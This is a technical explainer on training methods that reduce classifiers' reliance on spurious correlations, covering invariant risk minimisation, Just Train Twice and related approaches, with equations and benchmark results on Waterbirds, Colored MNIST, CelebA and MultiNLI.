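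All these benchmarks have a reasonable supply of rare examples for validation, and many real datasets don't. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared repair methods on small image datasets where the spurious correlation was very strong and also held in the validation data. They applied group DRO to a model that already relied on the spurious feature, once with true group labels and once with labels inferred by clustering maps of which pixels had influenced the model. Methods built on explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and deep feature reweighting. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds images altered so that only the spurious feature changes. (Bender helped to develop it.)

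Delzer and Bender also found that the clustering worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance, and that the validation set had too few rare examples for choosing settings reliably. Having so few rare examples is especially a problem for group DRO, because its results depend heavily on the choice of penalty or stopping point. Waterbirds avoids this problem because its validation set is balanced.

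## What does invariant risk minimisation require, and does it work?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses coarser labels than group DRO. It needs a class label for every example and a record of which environment the example came from, and the spurious correlation has to differ in strength between environments. Nobody has to label the spurious feature, such as the background of each photograph, or even suspect that it matters. IRM works in small examples and on the artificial dataset that its inventors built to demonstrate it. On real images it has not reliably beaten ordinary training, and later theory partly explains why.

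### The principle

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces the method with pictures of cows, mostly on grass, and camels, mostly in deserts. If 80% of the cows are on grass in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another, the difference suggests that grass isn't part of what makes something a cow. ERM can't use this difference because it pools the two sets of pictures.

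The principle is to find a representation of the input such that one and the same classifier is optimal on top of it in every training environment. Write $\Phi$ for the representation and $Y^e$ for the label in environment $e$. For the usual losses, the principle amounts to requiring that

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]$$

is the same in all environments for any value $h$ that occurs in them. A representation that includes the grass fails this test, since a grassy picture is more likely to show a cow in one country than in the other.

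### A worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the principle with a regression problem that has two inputs. $X_1$ is a cause of the target $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of it:

$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

There are two training environments, with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The table gives the coefficients that minimise the squared error in each.

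| Inputs used | Variance 10 | Variance 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| both | 0.09 on $X_1$, 0.91 on $X_2$ | 0.05 on $X_1$, 0.95 on $X_2$ |

Regressing $Y$ on both inputs gives $X_1$ a coefficient of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. $X_2$ gets most of the weight because it is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, while $X_1$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance 10 or 20. Only the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ is the same in both environments.

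This stable rule is much less accurate in training, with a mean squared error of 10 in the first environment, compared with 0.91 for the regression on both inputs. It has an advantage only when something disturbs $X_2$. If a new environment fixes $X_2$ at a million, the regression from the first environment predicts values around 909,000, while the stable rule's error doesn't change. So IRM is a good choice only for someone who expects the spurious correlation to change a lot.

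### Why not minimise the worst environment's error?

Group DRO could treat the two environments as its groups, but it would not find the stable rule. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, a solution that minimises the largest error over environments is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' errors. In the example, minimising any such average gives $X_2$ a weight between 0.91 and 0.95. The variances and covariances that determine the regression are all linear in $\sigma^2$, so a mixture of the two environments gives the same coefficients as a single environment with a variance between 10 and 20. Minimising the worst error gives a weight of 0.95, because the noisier environment has the larger error and its own regression minimises that error.

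Subtracting a baseline from each environment's error, so that noisy environments don't dominate, leads to another weighted average and so doesn't help.

The argument applies to group DRO over environments, but not to group DRO as Sagawa and colleagues used it on Waterbirds. Some mixtures of the four Waterbirds groups have no correlation between bird and background, which removes the incentive to use the background. But if cows are on grass 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, they are on grass between 80% and 90% of the time in any mixture of the two, so the correlation remains. Group labels make the problem easier, and IRM tries to do without them.

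### From the principle to a penalty

Let $R^e(f)$ be the expected loss of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, and let $w$ be the classifier on top of the representation. The principle then becomes a two-level optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

Minimising the sum favours accurate predictions, and the constraint requires the same $w$ to be optimal in each environment. Both parts are necessary. A representation that maps every input to zero can satisfy the constraint in the regression example, but its predictions are useless.

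The problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1} \, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole network and produces the final score, so the first term is the ordinary training loss. The classifier $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the score. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is nonzero when scaling all the scores slightly up or down would lower the loss in environment $e$. If the loss is convex and the gradient is zero, $w = 1$ is optimal for that environment. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the gradient penalty, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM.

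$w$ is fixed because, if training could change both parts, it could make the representation smaller and the classifier larger, which would shrink the penalty without altering any prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues rejected a more obvious penalty, the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment, because in the regression example it is discontinuous at the point where the representation stops using $X_2$.

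The same example shows how IRMv1 works. When the two environments are pooled equally, ERM gives $X_1$ a weight of 0.0625 and $X_2$ a weight of 0.9375. The gradient with respect to $w$ is then $+0.59$ in the first environment, where the predictions are too large, and $-0.59$ in the second, where they are too small. These gradients cancel in the pooled data, so ERM stops there. IRMv1 squares each gradient before adding them, so they cannot cancel. The only linear rules with zero penalty in both environments are the stable rule, $\hat{Y} = X_1$, and the rule that always predicts zero. The stable rule has the lower error.

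The penalty also needs a large weight, $\lambda$. Summed over the environments, the pooled ERM rule has an error of about 1.9 and a penalty of about 0.69, while the stable rule has an error of 30 and no penalty. The stable rule therefore has the lower total only if $\lambda$ is above about 41. The training data don't indicate how large $\lambda$ should be.

### What counts as an environment?

Records of where, when or with what device each example was collected often exist already, for example when hospitals pool their scans. Environment labels then take much less work to obtain than group labels.

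The data still has to be divided so that misleading correlations vary between the parts while the stable relation holds. Two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution, so every correlation looks stable across them. Similarly, if every hospital in the training data scans its sickest patients with a portable machine, for example, the link between that machine's mark and illness looks stable across hospitals. Arjovsky and colleagues also warn that splitting on arbitrary variables can produce varied environments but may introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation. Splitting by class label is an extreme case, because the label is then constant within each part and there is nothing to predict.

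The standard Waterbirds training set is not divided into environments, so someone who wanted to use IRM would first have to construct them. Some algorithms try to infer environments from the data, but inferred environments carry the same risk of error as inferred groups.

### Colored MNIST

The main demonstration of IRM on images is Colored MNIST, which resembles the ColorMNIST task on which Park and colleagues tested group DRO but comes divided into environments. Arjovsky and colleagues construct it from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits in three steps:

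1. Digits from 0 to 4 get one label, and digits from 5 to 9 get the other.
2. A random 25% of the labels switch to the other class.
3. Each digit gets a colour, red or green, that agrees with the final label in 80% of the examples in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

Colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, but not in the test. A classifier that used only colour would score 85% on average in training and 10% in the test. The best possible classifier that ignored colour would score 75% in both. The table shows the accuracy of small networks trained from scratch, averaged over ten runs.

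| Model | Training environments (%) | Test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Ideal invariant model | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

IRM lowers training accuracy by about 17 points and raises test accuracy by about 50. Its test accuracy is 6 points below that of a network trained without colour, so it has removed most of the reliance on colour without anyone labelling colour as the problem.

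This result is weaker because the experimenters chose IRM's settings using the test environment, which a real user by definition doesn't have. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. The ERM settings were arbitrary. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) reports that the IRM search, which had 50 trials, selected a penalty weight of about 91,257, applied at full strength only after 190 of the 501 passes through the data.

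The advantage does not come only from this tuning. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks for each method with random settings, and IRM had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. However, the IRM network that did best on the IRM objective in the training environments had a notably higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero. Some settings therefore work well, but we can't identify them from the training environments.

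The label noise also matters. Ramé and colleagues reran the experiment with the published settings and got similar test accuracies, 65.6% for IRM and 14.0% for ERM. When they removed the noise, so that shape fully determined the label, ERM scored 91.8% and IRM 82.2%. The settings came from the noisy version, so better tuning might have helped IRM, but two other penalties, including their own, scored between 93% and 96% with the same settings.

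Arjovsky and colleagues anticipated part of this. In a dialogue at the end of their paper, they suggest that ERM is especially useful when some predictor can achieve zero error in every environment, and that it has a good chance of succeeding when the task is to predict the labels people assign to images. Much ordinary image classification fits this description, including Waterbirds, where the bird determines the label.

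### Where the penalty misses the invariant rule

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the predictions by the same factor would help. The full principle is stricter because it allows any classifier on top of the representation, including one that raises some predictions and lowers others. Kamath and colleagues show that this difference matters even in a version of Colored MNIST with only two binary inputs, one for shape and one for colour.

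With the original proportions, both versions of IRM find the rule that uses shape alone. Kamath and colleagues then made shape the more reliable cue, wrong 10% of the time in every environment. Colour was wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% of the time in the test environment. The table gives the squared-error losses, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. "Rescaling test only" is IRMv1 with an infinitely large penalty weight.

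| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full principle | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, rescaling test only | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version relies on colour even more than ERM does. With labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$, consider the cases where the shape indicates $+1$. If the colour agrees, the practical rule predicts 0.96, but the true average label is 0.95 in the first training environment and 0.93 in the second. If the colour disagrees, the rule predicts 0.29, but the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The rule is therefore overconfident when the colour agrees and too cautious when it disagrees. These errors cancel exactly in the penalty, which measures the effect of rescaling all the predictions by a common factor.

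More environments of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. The condition for zero penalty is linear in colour's error rate, so a rule that satisfies it at two error rates satisfies it at all of them. IRM would still choose the wrong rule however many training environments were added, if colour was wrong less than 28% of the time in each.

This counterexample is less damaging than it looks from the losses, because all three trained rules give the same yes-or-no answers. The sign of the prediction always follows the shape, so the rules differ only in confidence, and each would be 90% accurate in the test. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on the corresponding images, IRM and ERM had about the same test loss, although IRM did worse than ERM in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

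The result also doesn't refute the full principle. Kamath and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of inputs and labels, almost any two environments are enough to identify all the truly invariant predictors, provided that the environments vary smoothly in a technical sense. But even under the full principle, there may be several invariant predictors, and the one with the lowest training loss can do worse than another in other environments. The full principle also has a problem with finite samples, where no useful predictor is exactly invariant. In one example, changing the error rates of three environments by half a percentage point or less left the always-zero rule as the solution when the penalty weight was infinite, so a very large $\lambda$ can be as harmful as a small one.

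### How many environments does it take?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which each input combines invariant features with $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. If the input is a linear mixture of these features and the representation is also linear, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor only when the number of training environments exceeds $d_e$. With fewer environments, its optimal solution relies on environmental features.

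For example, suppose there are two environmental features with equal noise. Their averages for the positive class are 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. Each feature's average changes, but their sum averages 3 in both environments, so the sum looks invariant, and using it improves the predictions. In a third environment with averages of $-2$ and $-1$, the sum would average $-3$ and no longer look invariant. In general, every new environment rules out one more combination, and a photograph could easily have hundreds of environmental features.

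In the original paper, Arjovsky and colleagues prove a similar condition for the linear case. Invariance carries over to all environments if there are more than $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different training environments, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the rank of the representation. They call this number pessimistic, since two environments were enough for Colored MNIST. Their explanation is that in some problems no representation can match across even two environments unless it captures the right features. Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition for the linear case would also allow two environments, because Colored MNIST has a single spurious feature and the condition then requires more than one environment.

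The result is worse for non-linear representations. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs near the training data and behaves like ERM on all other inputs. In high dimensions, almost all the training data fall in the region where it uses only invariant features, so its IRMv1 penalty is close to zero and training does little to rule it out. In a test environment far enough from the training environments, it makes the same predictions as ERM on nearly all inputs. If the correlations reverse strongly enough there, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

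This theorem shows that such a predictor exists and has a nearly optimal score, but not that gradient descent would find it. The IRM networks on Colored MNIST evidently found something better. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise where the training data lie. They cite Ahuja, Wang and others (2021), who argue that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only when the environments overlap substantially. Colored MNIST meets that condition because every environment contains red and green versions of every digit, but photographs from one set of cameras and drawings from another source overlap too little to meet it.

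### Does IRM beat well-tuned ordinary training?

Domain generalisation studies how to train a model on several environments, called domains, so that it does well in a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for domain generalisation methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, holding out each environment in turn, and trained 45,900 networks. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the five datasets of real images and trained a smaller network on the two artificial ones, including Colored MNIST.

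DomainBed fixes the rule for choosing settings and gives every algorithm 20 random trials. The table compares ERM and IRM under three such rules. The Colored MNIST figures average the results from holding out each of the three environments in turn, so they aren't comparable with those in the original IRM paper.

| Data used to choose settings | ERM, all datasets (%) | IRM, all datasets (%) | ERM, Colored MNIST (%) | IRM, Colored MNIST (%) |
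|---|---|---|---|---|
| held-out part of the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| each training environment in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| held-out part of the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM has a higher average accuracy than ERM only when the settings are chosen using the test environment, and that small lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM 69.0% under the same rule. Without access to the test environment, IRM loses almost all of its advantage even on Colored MNIST, which its inventors designed for it. Group DRO, with environments as its groups, averages less than ERM under all three rules.

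Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strength to a larger network than earlier studies had used, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, their ERM reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method they cite. They do not rule out that another method, applied with the same care, could improve on ERM.

Later results do not favour IRM either. Ramé and colleagues report scores from the 2021 version of DomainBed, with settings chosen on the test environment, where ERM averages 68.7% and IRM 66.9%. They also note that the *WILDS* benchmark study found no improvement over ERM when it restricted the search for settings.

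IRM is meant to deal with correlations that change in strength between environments, and most of DomainBed arguably doesn't test this. Colored MNIST is the only one of its seven datasets built around such a change. In the real datasets, the style of the images changes from one environment to the next, but the relation between an image and its correct label probably doesn't, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge. DomainBed is therefore weak evidence about IRM's original purpose, but much stronger evidence against using IRM as a general replacement for ERM whenever the data come from several sources.

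Comparing environments may still help with a different penalty. Fishr, proposed by Ramé and colleagues, makes the variance of the gradients similar across environments. With settings chosen on the test environment, it averages 70.8% accuracy and beats ERM on all five real datasets, though on some by less than the margin of error. Without Colored MNIST, it leads CORAL, an older method that matches the covariance of the features, by only 0.1 points.

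### Invariance in models like CLIP

All of these networks were either trained from scratch or pretrained in the older way, like ResNet-50. Recent evidence on CLIP concerns a different form of invariance. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) studies DANN, which trains the features so that a second network can't tell which environment an image came from. It warns that imposing such invariance naively on CLIP risks catastrophic forgetting, in which further training destroys knowledge from pretraining. The warning may not fully apply to IRM, which matches the features' relation to the label rather than their distribution. But a penalty weight in the tens of thousands could plausibly do similar damage to a pretrained network.

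According to the paper, the usual benchmarks may also be too easy for such models. CLIP's pretraining data probably included many cartoons, paintings and sketches, so a good score on held-out sketches is weak evidence of how well the model would handle an environment it hadn't seen in pretraining.

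## Can a model's own errors replace group labels?

Group DRO needs a group label on every training example, and IRM needs an environment label. The mistakes of an ordinary ERM model contain some of the same information, because a model that relies on the background fails mostly on birds with an unusual background. Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu and colleagues, uses these mistakes in place of group labels on the training data. On the four standard benchmarks, it achieves most of group DRO's gain in worst-group accuracy, with some loss of average accuracy. It still needs group labels on the validation data to choose its settings.

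### The two training runs

JTT has four steps:

1. Train a first model with ERM for a limited number of epochs, $T$.
2. Run this model on its own training data and collect every example that it gets wrong. These examples form the error set, $E$.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second model on the new set with ERM, and discard the first.

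Repeating the examples has the same effect as giving them a larger weight in the loss:

$$J(\theta) = \lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

With $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 1$ this is ordinary ERM.

The first model has to stop training early because it would otherwise fit every training example, leaving the error set empty, and the second run would repeat ordinary training. Stopping too early is also a problem, since a model that has learned very little makes mistakes of every kind. When Liu and colleagues varied $T$ from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower on either side. They chose 60 epochs for Waterbirds, one for CelebA and two for each of the text benchmarks, which have far more training examples.

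The method depends on the network learning the spurious attribute before it learns the exceptions. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) studied when this happens, using a version of Colored MNIST in which colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images. A network trained to recognise the digit scored 50.3% on balanced test data, compared with 96.4% after training on balanced data. When the network was trained to name the colour instead, its accuracy stayed at almost 100%. So a correlated cue lowered accuracy only when it was easier to learn than the class. In those cases, the loss on images that fit the correlation quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell later. JTT's first model needs to stop training after it has learned the correlation but before it learns the exceptions.

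### Waterbirds in numbers

On Waterbirds, the error set contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). Those 49 make up 19.1% of the error set, so it has about 257 images. With an upweighting factor of 100, the second model's training set has $257 \times 100 + 4{,}538 = 30{,}238$ images, of which $49 \times 100 + 7 = 4{,}907$ are waterbirds on land. Their share of the training set rises from 1.2% to 16.2%.

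Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each of the other groups is in the error set, which gives approximate counts for them.

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share before (%) | Share after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1.2 | 16.2 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 3.8 | 23.2 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22.0 | 48.0 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 3 | 73.0 | 12.6 |

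More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the background matches the correct label. Liu and colleagues suggest that these images are misclassified because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a briefly trained model tends to predict "landbird". Their conference slides also show that the water is hard to see in some of these photographs.

Even so, the new training set removes most of the benefit of relying on the background. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the original images but only about 61% of the new set. Always answering "waterbird" would do better on the new set, at about 64%.

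Each epoch of the second run in "Just Train Twice" covers about 6.3 times as many images as an epoch on the original data, so the run takes more compute than you would expect from the name.

### How close does it get to group DRO?

The table gives worst-group test accuracy. The last column is JTT's gain over ERM as a share of group DRO's gain.

| Benchmark | ERM (%) | JTT (%) | Group DRO (%) | Gap closed (%) |
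|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 75 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 81 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 48 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 95 |

The last column averages 75%, matching the figure in the current version of Liu and colleagues' paper. The abstract on the conference proceedings page still gives 85%, and the conference slides, which are based on slightly different results, give 73%.

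JTT's average accuracy is lower than ERM's by 4.0 points on Waterbirds, 7.6 on CelebA, 3.8 on MultiNLI and 1.5 on CivilComments. On CelebA, JTT's average accuracy of 88.0% is also 4.9 points below group DRO's, so the missing group labels lower both average and worst-group accuracy on that dataset.

The large differences between benchmarks depend partly on how well the error set picks out the worst group. Suppose a group makes up a share $p$ of the training data, and the error set makes up a share $e$ of the data and contains a fraction $r$ of the group. After upweighting, the group's share is

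$$p \cdot \frac{1 + (\lambda_{\text{up}} - 1)\, r}{1 + (\lambda_{\text{up}} - 1)\, e}$$

As $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ grows, this approaches $pr/e$, the group's share of the error set. If few of the errors come from the worst group, a larger factor can't compensate for that. The next table applies the formula to the settings Liu and colleagues chose. Here, the worst group is the one on which their ERM model had the lowest test accuracy.

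| Benchmark | Worst group caught (%) | Its share of the error set (%) | Factor | Share before (%) | Share after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.5 | 19.1 | 100 | 1.2 | 16.2 |
| CelebA | 94.7 | 9.4 | 50 | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| MultiNLI | 67.1 | 2.2 | 6 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| CivilComments | 96.9 | 7.8 | 6 | 0.9 | 3.4 |

Judging by the figures, the first model gets around 30% of the MultiNLI training examples wrong. The worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word, makes up only 2.2% of these errors, so upsampling the errors barely changes the group's share of the training data. JTT probably helps on MultiNLI mainly by weakening the correlation between negation and contradiction. Contradictions with a negation word, the easiest group, appear in the error set at only 0.19 times their usual rate, so their share of the training data falls.

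The 95% on CivilComments is less impressive than it looks. Group DRO is not designed for overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues ran it with only four, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any identity. A better group DRO result would have left JTT with a larger gap to close. The error set also seems to carry little information about identities. Toxic comments appear in it at about 8.5 times their usual rate whichever identity they mention, and non-toxic comments at less than a tenth of theirs. The first model apparently classified almost everything as non-toxic, so the error set is roughly the toxic class. Upweighting that class would do much the same thing using only class labels, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that class balancing performs comparably to group DRO on this benchmark.

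### Which errors matter?

JTT seems to work because its error set contains the right proportions of each group, rather than because it contains especially informative images. When Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The error set therefore works as a rough substitute for group labels.

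The proportions of the groups in the error set matter, including those of groups that fit the correlation. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. When they used the true group labels to upweight only the exceptions to the correlation, it was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, far below JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%. In both datasets one class is much rarer than the other, and upweighting JTT's error set helps to correct this imbalance as well as the spurious correlation.

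Another of their experiments appears to contradict the first swap. They merged the two groups that fit the correlation, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and replaced the error-set images from this merged group with random images from the same group. Worst-group accuracy dropped significantly, probably because the replacement changed the class proportions, which Liu and colleagues mention as one possible explanation. By the counts above, about 136 of the 139 images they replaced were waterbirds, while a random draw of the same size from the merged group would include only about 32.

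If JTT mainly recovers group proportions, it should perform about as well as fixed weights based on true group labels. It nearly does on the image benchmarks, where Sagawa and colleagues' upweighting scored 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, each within about two points of JTT. On MultiNLI, JTT scored 72.6%, well above upweighting's 64.8%, perhaps because JTT's weights depend on which examples are hard as well as on which groups are small. The two sets of experiments used different tuning, so small differences between their scores mean little.

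### Why not upweight whatever has the highest loss?

An older approach also needs no group labels on the training data. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) DRO minimises the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples with the highest loss. It is a form of distributionally robust optimisation in which the weights $q_i$ on the $n$ examples can vary up to a limit:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \;\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1$$

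The maximum puts all the weight on the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest loss. No group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data can have a higher average loss than these examples, so a low value of the objective guarantees a low training loss for every such group, without anyone naming the groups. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, made the method practical for large datasets. For convex losses, they proved that the number of gradient evaluations their algorithms need does not depend on the size of the training set. Liu and colleagues adapted the implementation by Levy and colleagues.

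CVaR DRO scored 75.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments. It beat ERM by 17 points on CelebA but by only 0.1 to 3.3 points on the others, and JTT scored higher than CVaR DRO on all four.

One reason is that the guarantee covers every sufficiently large subset of the data, and most such subsets don't correspond to any group of interest. The best $\alpha$ on Waterbirds was 0.2, which selects 959 images. Even if all 56 waterbirds on land were selected, they would make up less than 6% of those images. A smaller $\alpha$ can leave out most of the group. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to match the size of the smallest group, but the highest-loss examples included only about 13% of the blond men, compared with almost 95% for JTT's error set.

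The other reason is that the highest-loss examples keep changing. During training on Waterbirds, the proportion of waterbirds on land that CVaR DRO upweighted fluctuated, at times falling to 20%. JTT upweights the same 87.5% throughout.

To test whether this instability is harmful, Liu and colleagues modified JTT to recompute the error set from the second model's mistakes every $K$ epochs. They trained the first model for 50 epochs and retuned the other settings for each value of $K$.

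| Epochs between updates ($K$) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| never (standard JTT) | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| 50 | 88.6 | 93.1 |
| 30 | 86.8 | 91.4 |
| 20 | 72.1 | 86.3 |
| 10 | 77.1 | 89.2 |

Updating the error set every 10 or 20 epochs removes most or all of JTT's advantage over ERM, while updating it every 30 or 50 epochs does no harm. These results show only that frequent updates are harmful, although Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping the error set fixed is critical. A plausible explanation for the harm is that once the second model learns to recognise waterbirds on land, they drop out of the error set and lose their extra weight, and the model starts to rely on the background again.

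Group DRO also changes its weights throughout training, but it gives every example in a group the same weight, so an example doesn't lose its extra weight as soon as the model gets it right.

### Other ways to infer the groups

Several related methods also start from a model that relies on the spurious attribute but use it differently. (Some contrastive methods infer groups in this way too.)

Learning from Failure, the method that Nam and colleagues built on their findings about the order of learning, trains two networks at the same time. The first is deliberately biased. Its loss is $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives the correct class and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the usual cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.5$, an example with $p = 0.81$ keeps 90% of its usual influence, while one with $p = 0.04$ keeps only 20%. The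 first network therefore concentrates on the examples it already finds easy. The second network gives each example the weight

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the second network. If they are 2.0 and 0.5, the weight is 0.8. If they are 0.1 and 0.4, it is 0.2.

When colour matched the digit in 99.5% of the training images, this method raised accuracy on balanced test data from 35.3% to 63.4%, compared with 59.7% for group DRO with true labels. It did less well in Liu and colleagues' comparison on the standard benchmarks, where its worst-group accuracy was 78.0% on Waterbirds, 77.2% on CelebA, 70.2% on MultiNLI and 58.8% on CivilComments, below JTT's on all four. Liu and colleagues argue that updating the two networks together tends to make training unstable.

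Environment inference splits the training data into artificial environments for IRM or group DRO. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) start with a fixed ERM model and look for the split into two environments that maximises its IRM penalty. They prove, for binary features and labels, that if the ERM model relies entirely on the spurious attribute, the split that maximises the penalty separates the examples where the attribute agrees with the class from those where it doesn't. Such a model gets all the examples in the first environment right and all those in the second wrong, so the second environment is the same as JTT's error set.

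Creager and colleagues report that their method improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 18% relative to ERM. On Colored MNIST, IRM did better with the inferred environments than with the original hand-made ones. In the ideal inferred environments, colour agrees with the label 100% of the time in one and 0% in the other, instead of 80% and 90% in the hand-made ones, so it is much clearer that colour is unreliable. But the proof requires a first model that relies only on the spurious attribute. If ERM learns to use both the bird and the background, as it does on Waterbirds, the inferred environments may still be useful, but the guarantee no longer applies. JTT has the same weakness, because the errors of a first model that doesn't rely on the attribute contain little information about it.

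Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, avoid this dependence on errors by training on part of the group-labelled data that JTT uses only for validation. They train a network to predict the spurious attribute, such as the background, instead of the class. The network also learns from its own confident predictions on unlabelled images. Because it becomes confident about the common groups first, they set a separate confidence threshold for each group so that all groups contribute equal numbers of examples. They then use the predictions as group labels for group DRO.

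This usually works better than relying on errors. Nguyen and colleagues report that Spread Spurious Attribute reached worst-group accuracies of 89.0% on Waterbirds, 89.8% on CelebA, 76.6% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments. It beats JTT by almost nine points on CelebA and by less than one on CivilComments. (Their table gives JTT 88.1% on CelebA, apparently a misprint for 81.1%.) It also needs few group labels, reaching 86.7% on CelebA with only 993 of the 182,637 training and validation images labelled by group.

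### What if the labels are wrong?

A prediction can also count as an error because the example's class label is wrong. JTT can't distinguish such an example from a rare but correctly labelled one, so it repeats both. Stopping the first model's training early makes mislabelled examples more likely to enter the error set, because networks also learn randomly labelled examples late in training, as Learning from Failure (Nam et al.) noted. If 1% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong, there would be 48 mislabelled images, almost as many as the 49 waterbirds on land in the error set. If the first model's predictions disagreed with all those labels, the second model would see each wrong label 100 times per epoch.

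Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, tested a partial remedy on MultiNLI and on FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence. They measured how far each example's embedding was from the average for its labelled class, allowing for the spread of the class in each direction. They then removed the outliers from the error set (2,077 examples in FEVER and 1,821 in MultiNLI) so that these examples kept their normal weight in the second run.

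Chen and colleagues also read random samples of 100 outliers and 100 other training examples from each dataset. In FEVER they found 24 labelling errors among the outliers and 1 among the others, and in MultiNLI they found 10 and 4. The filter finds some wrong labels, but most of the examples it flags are labelled correctly.

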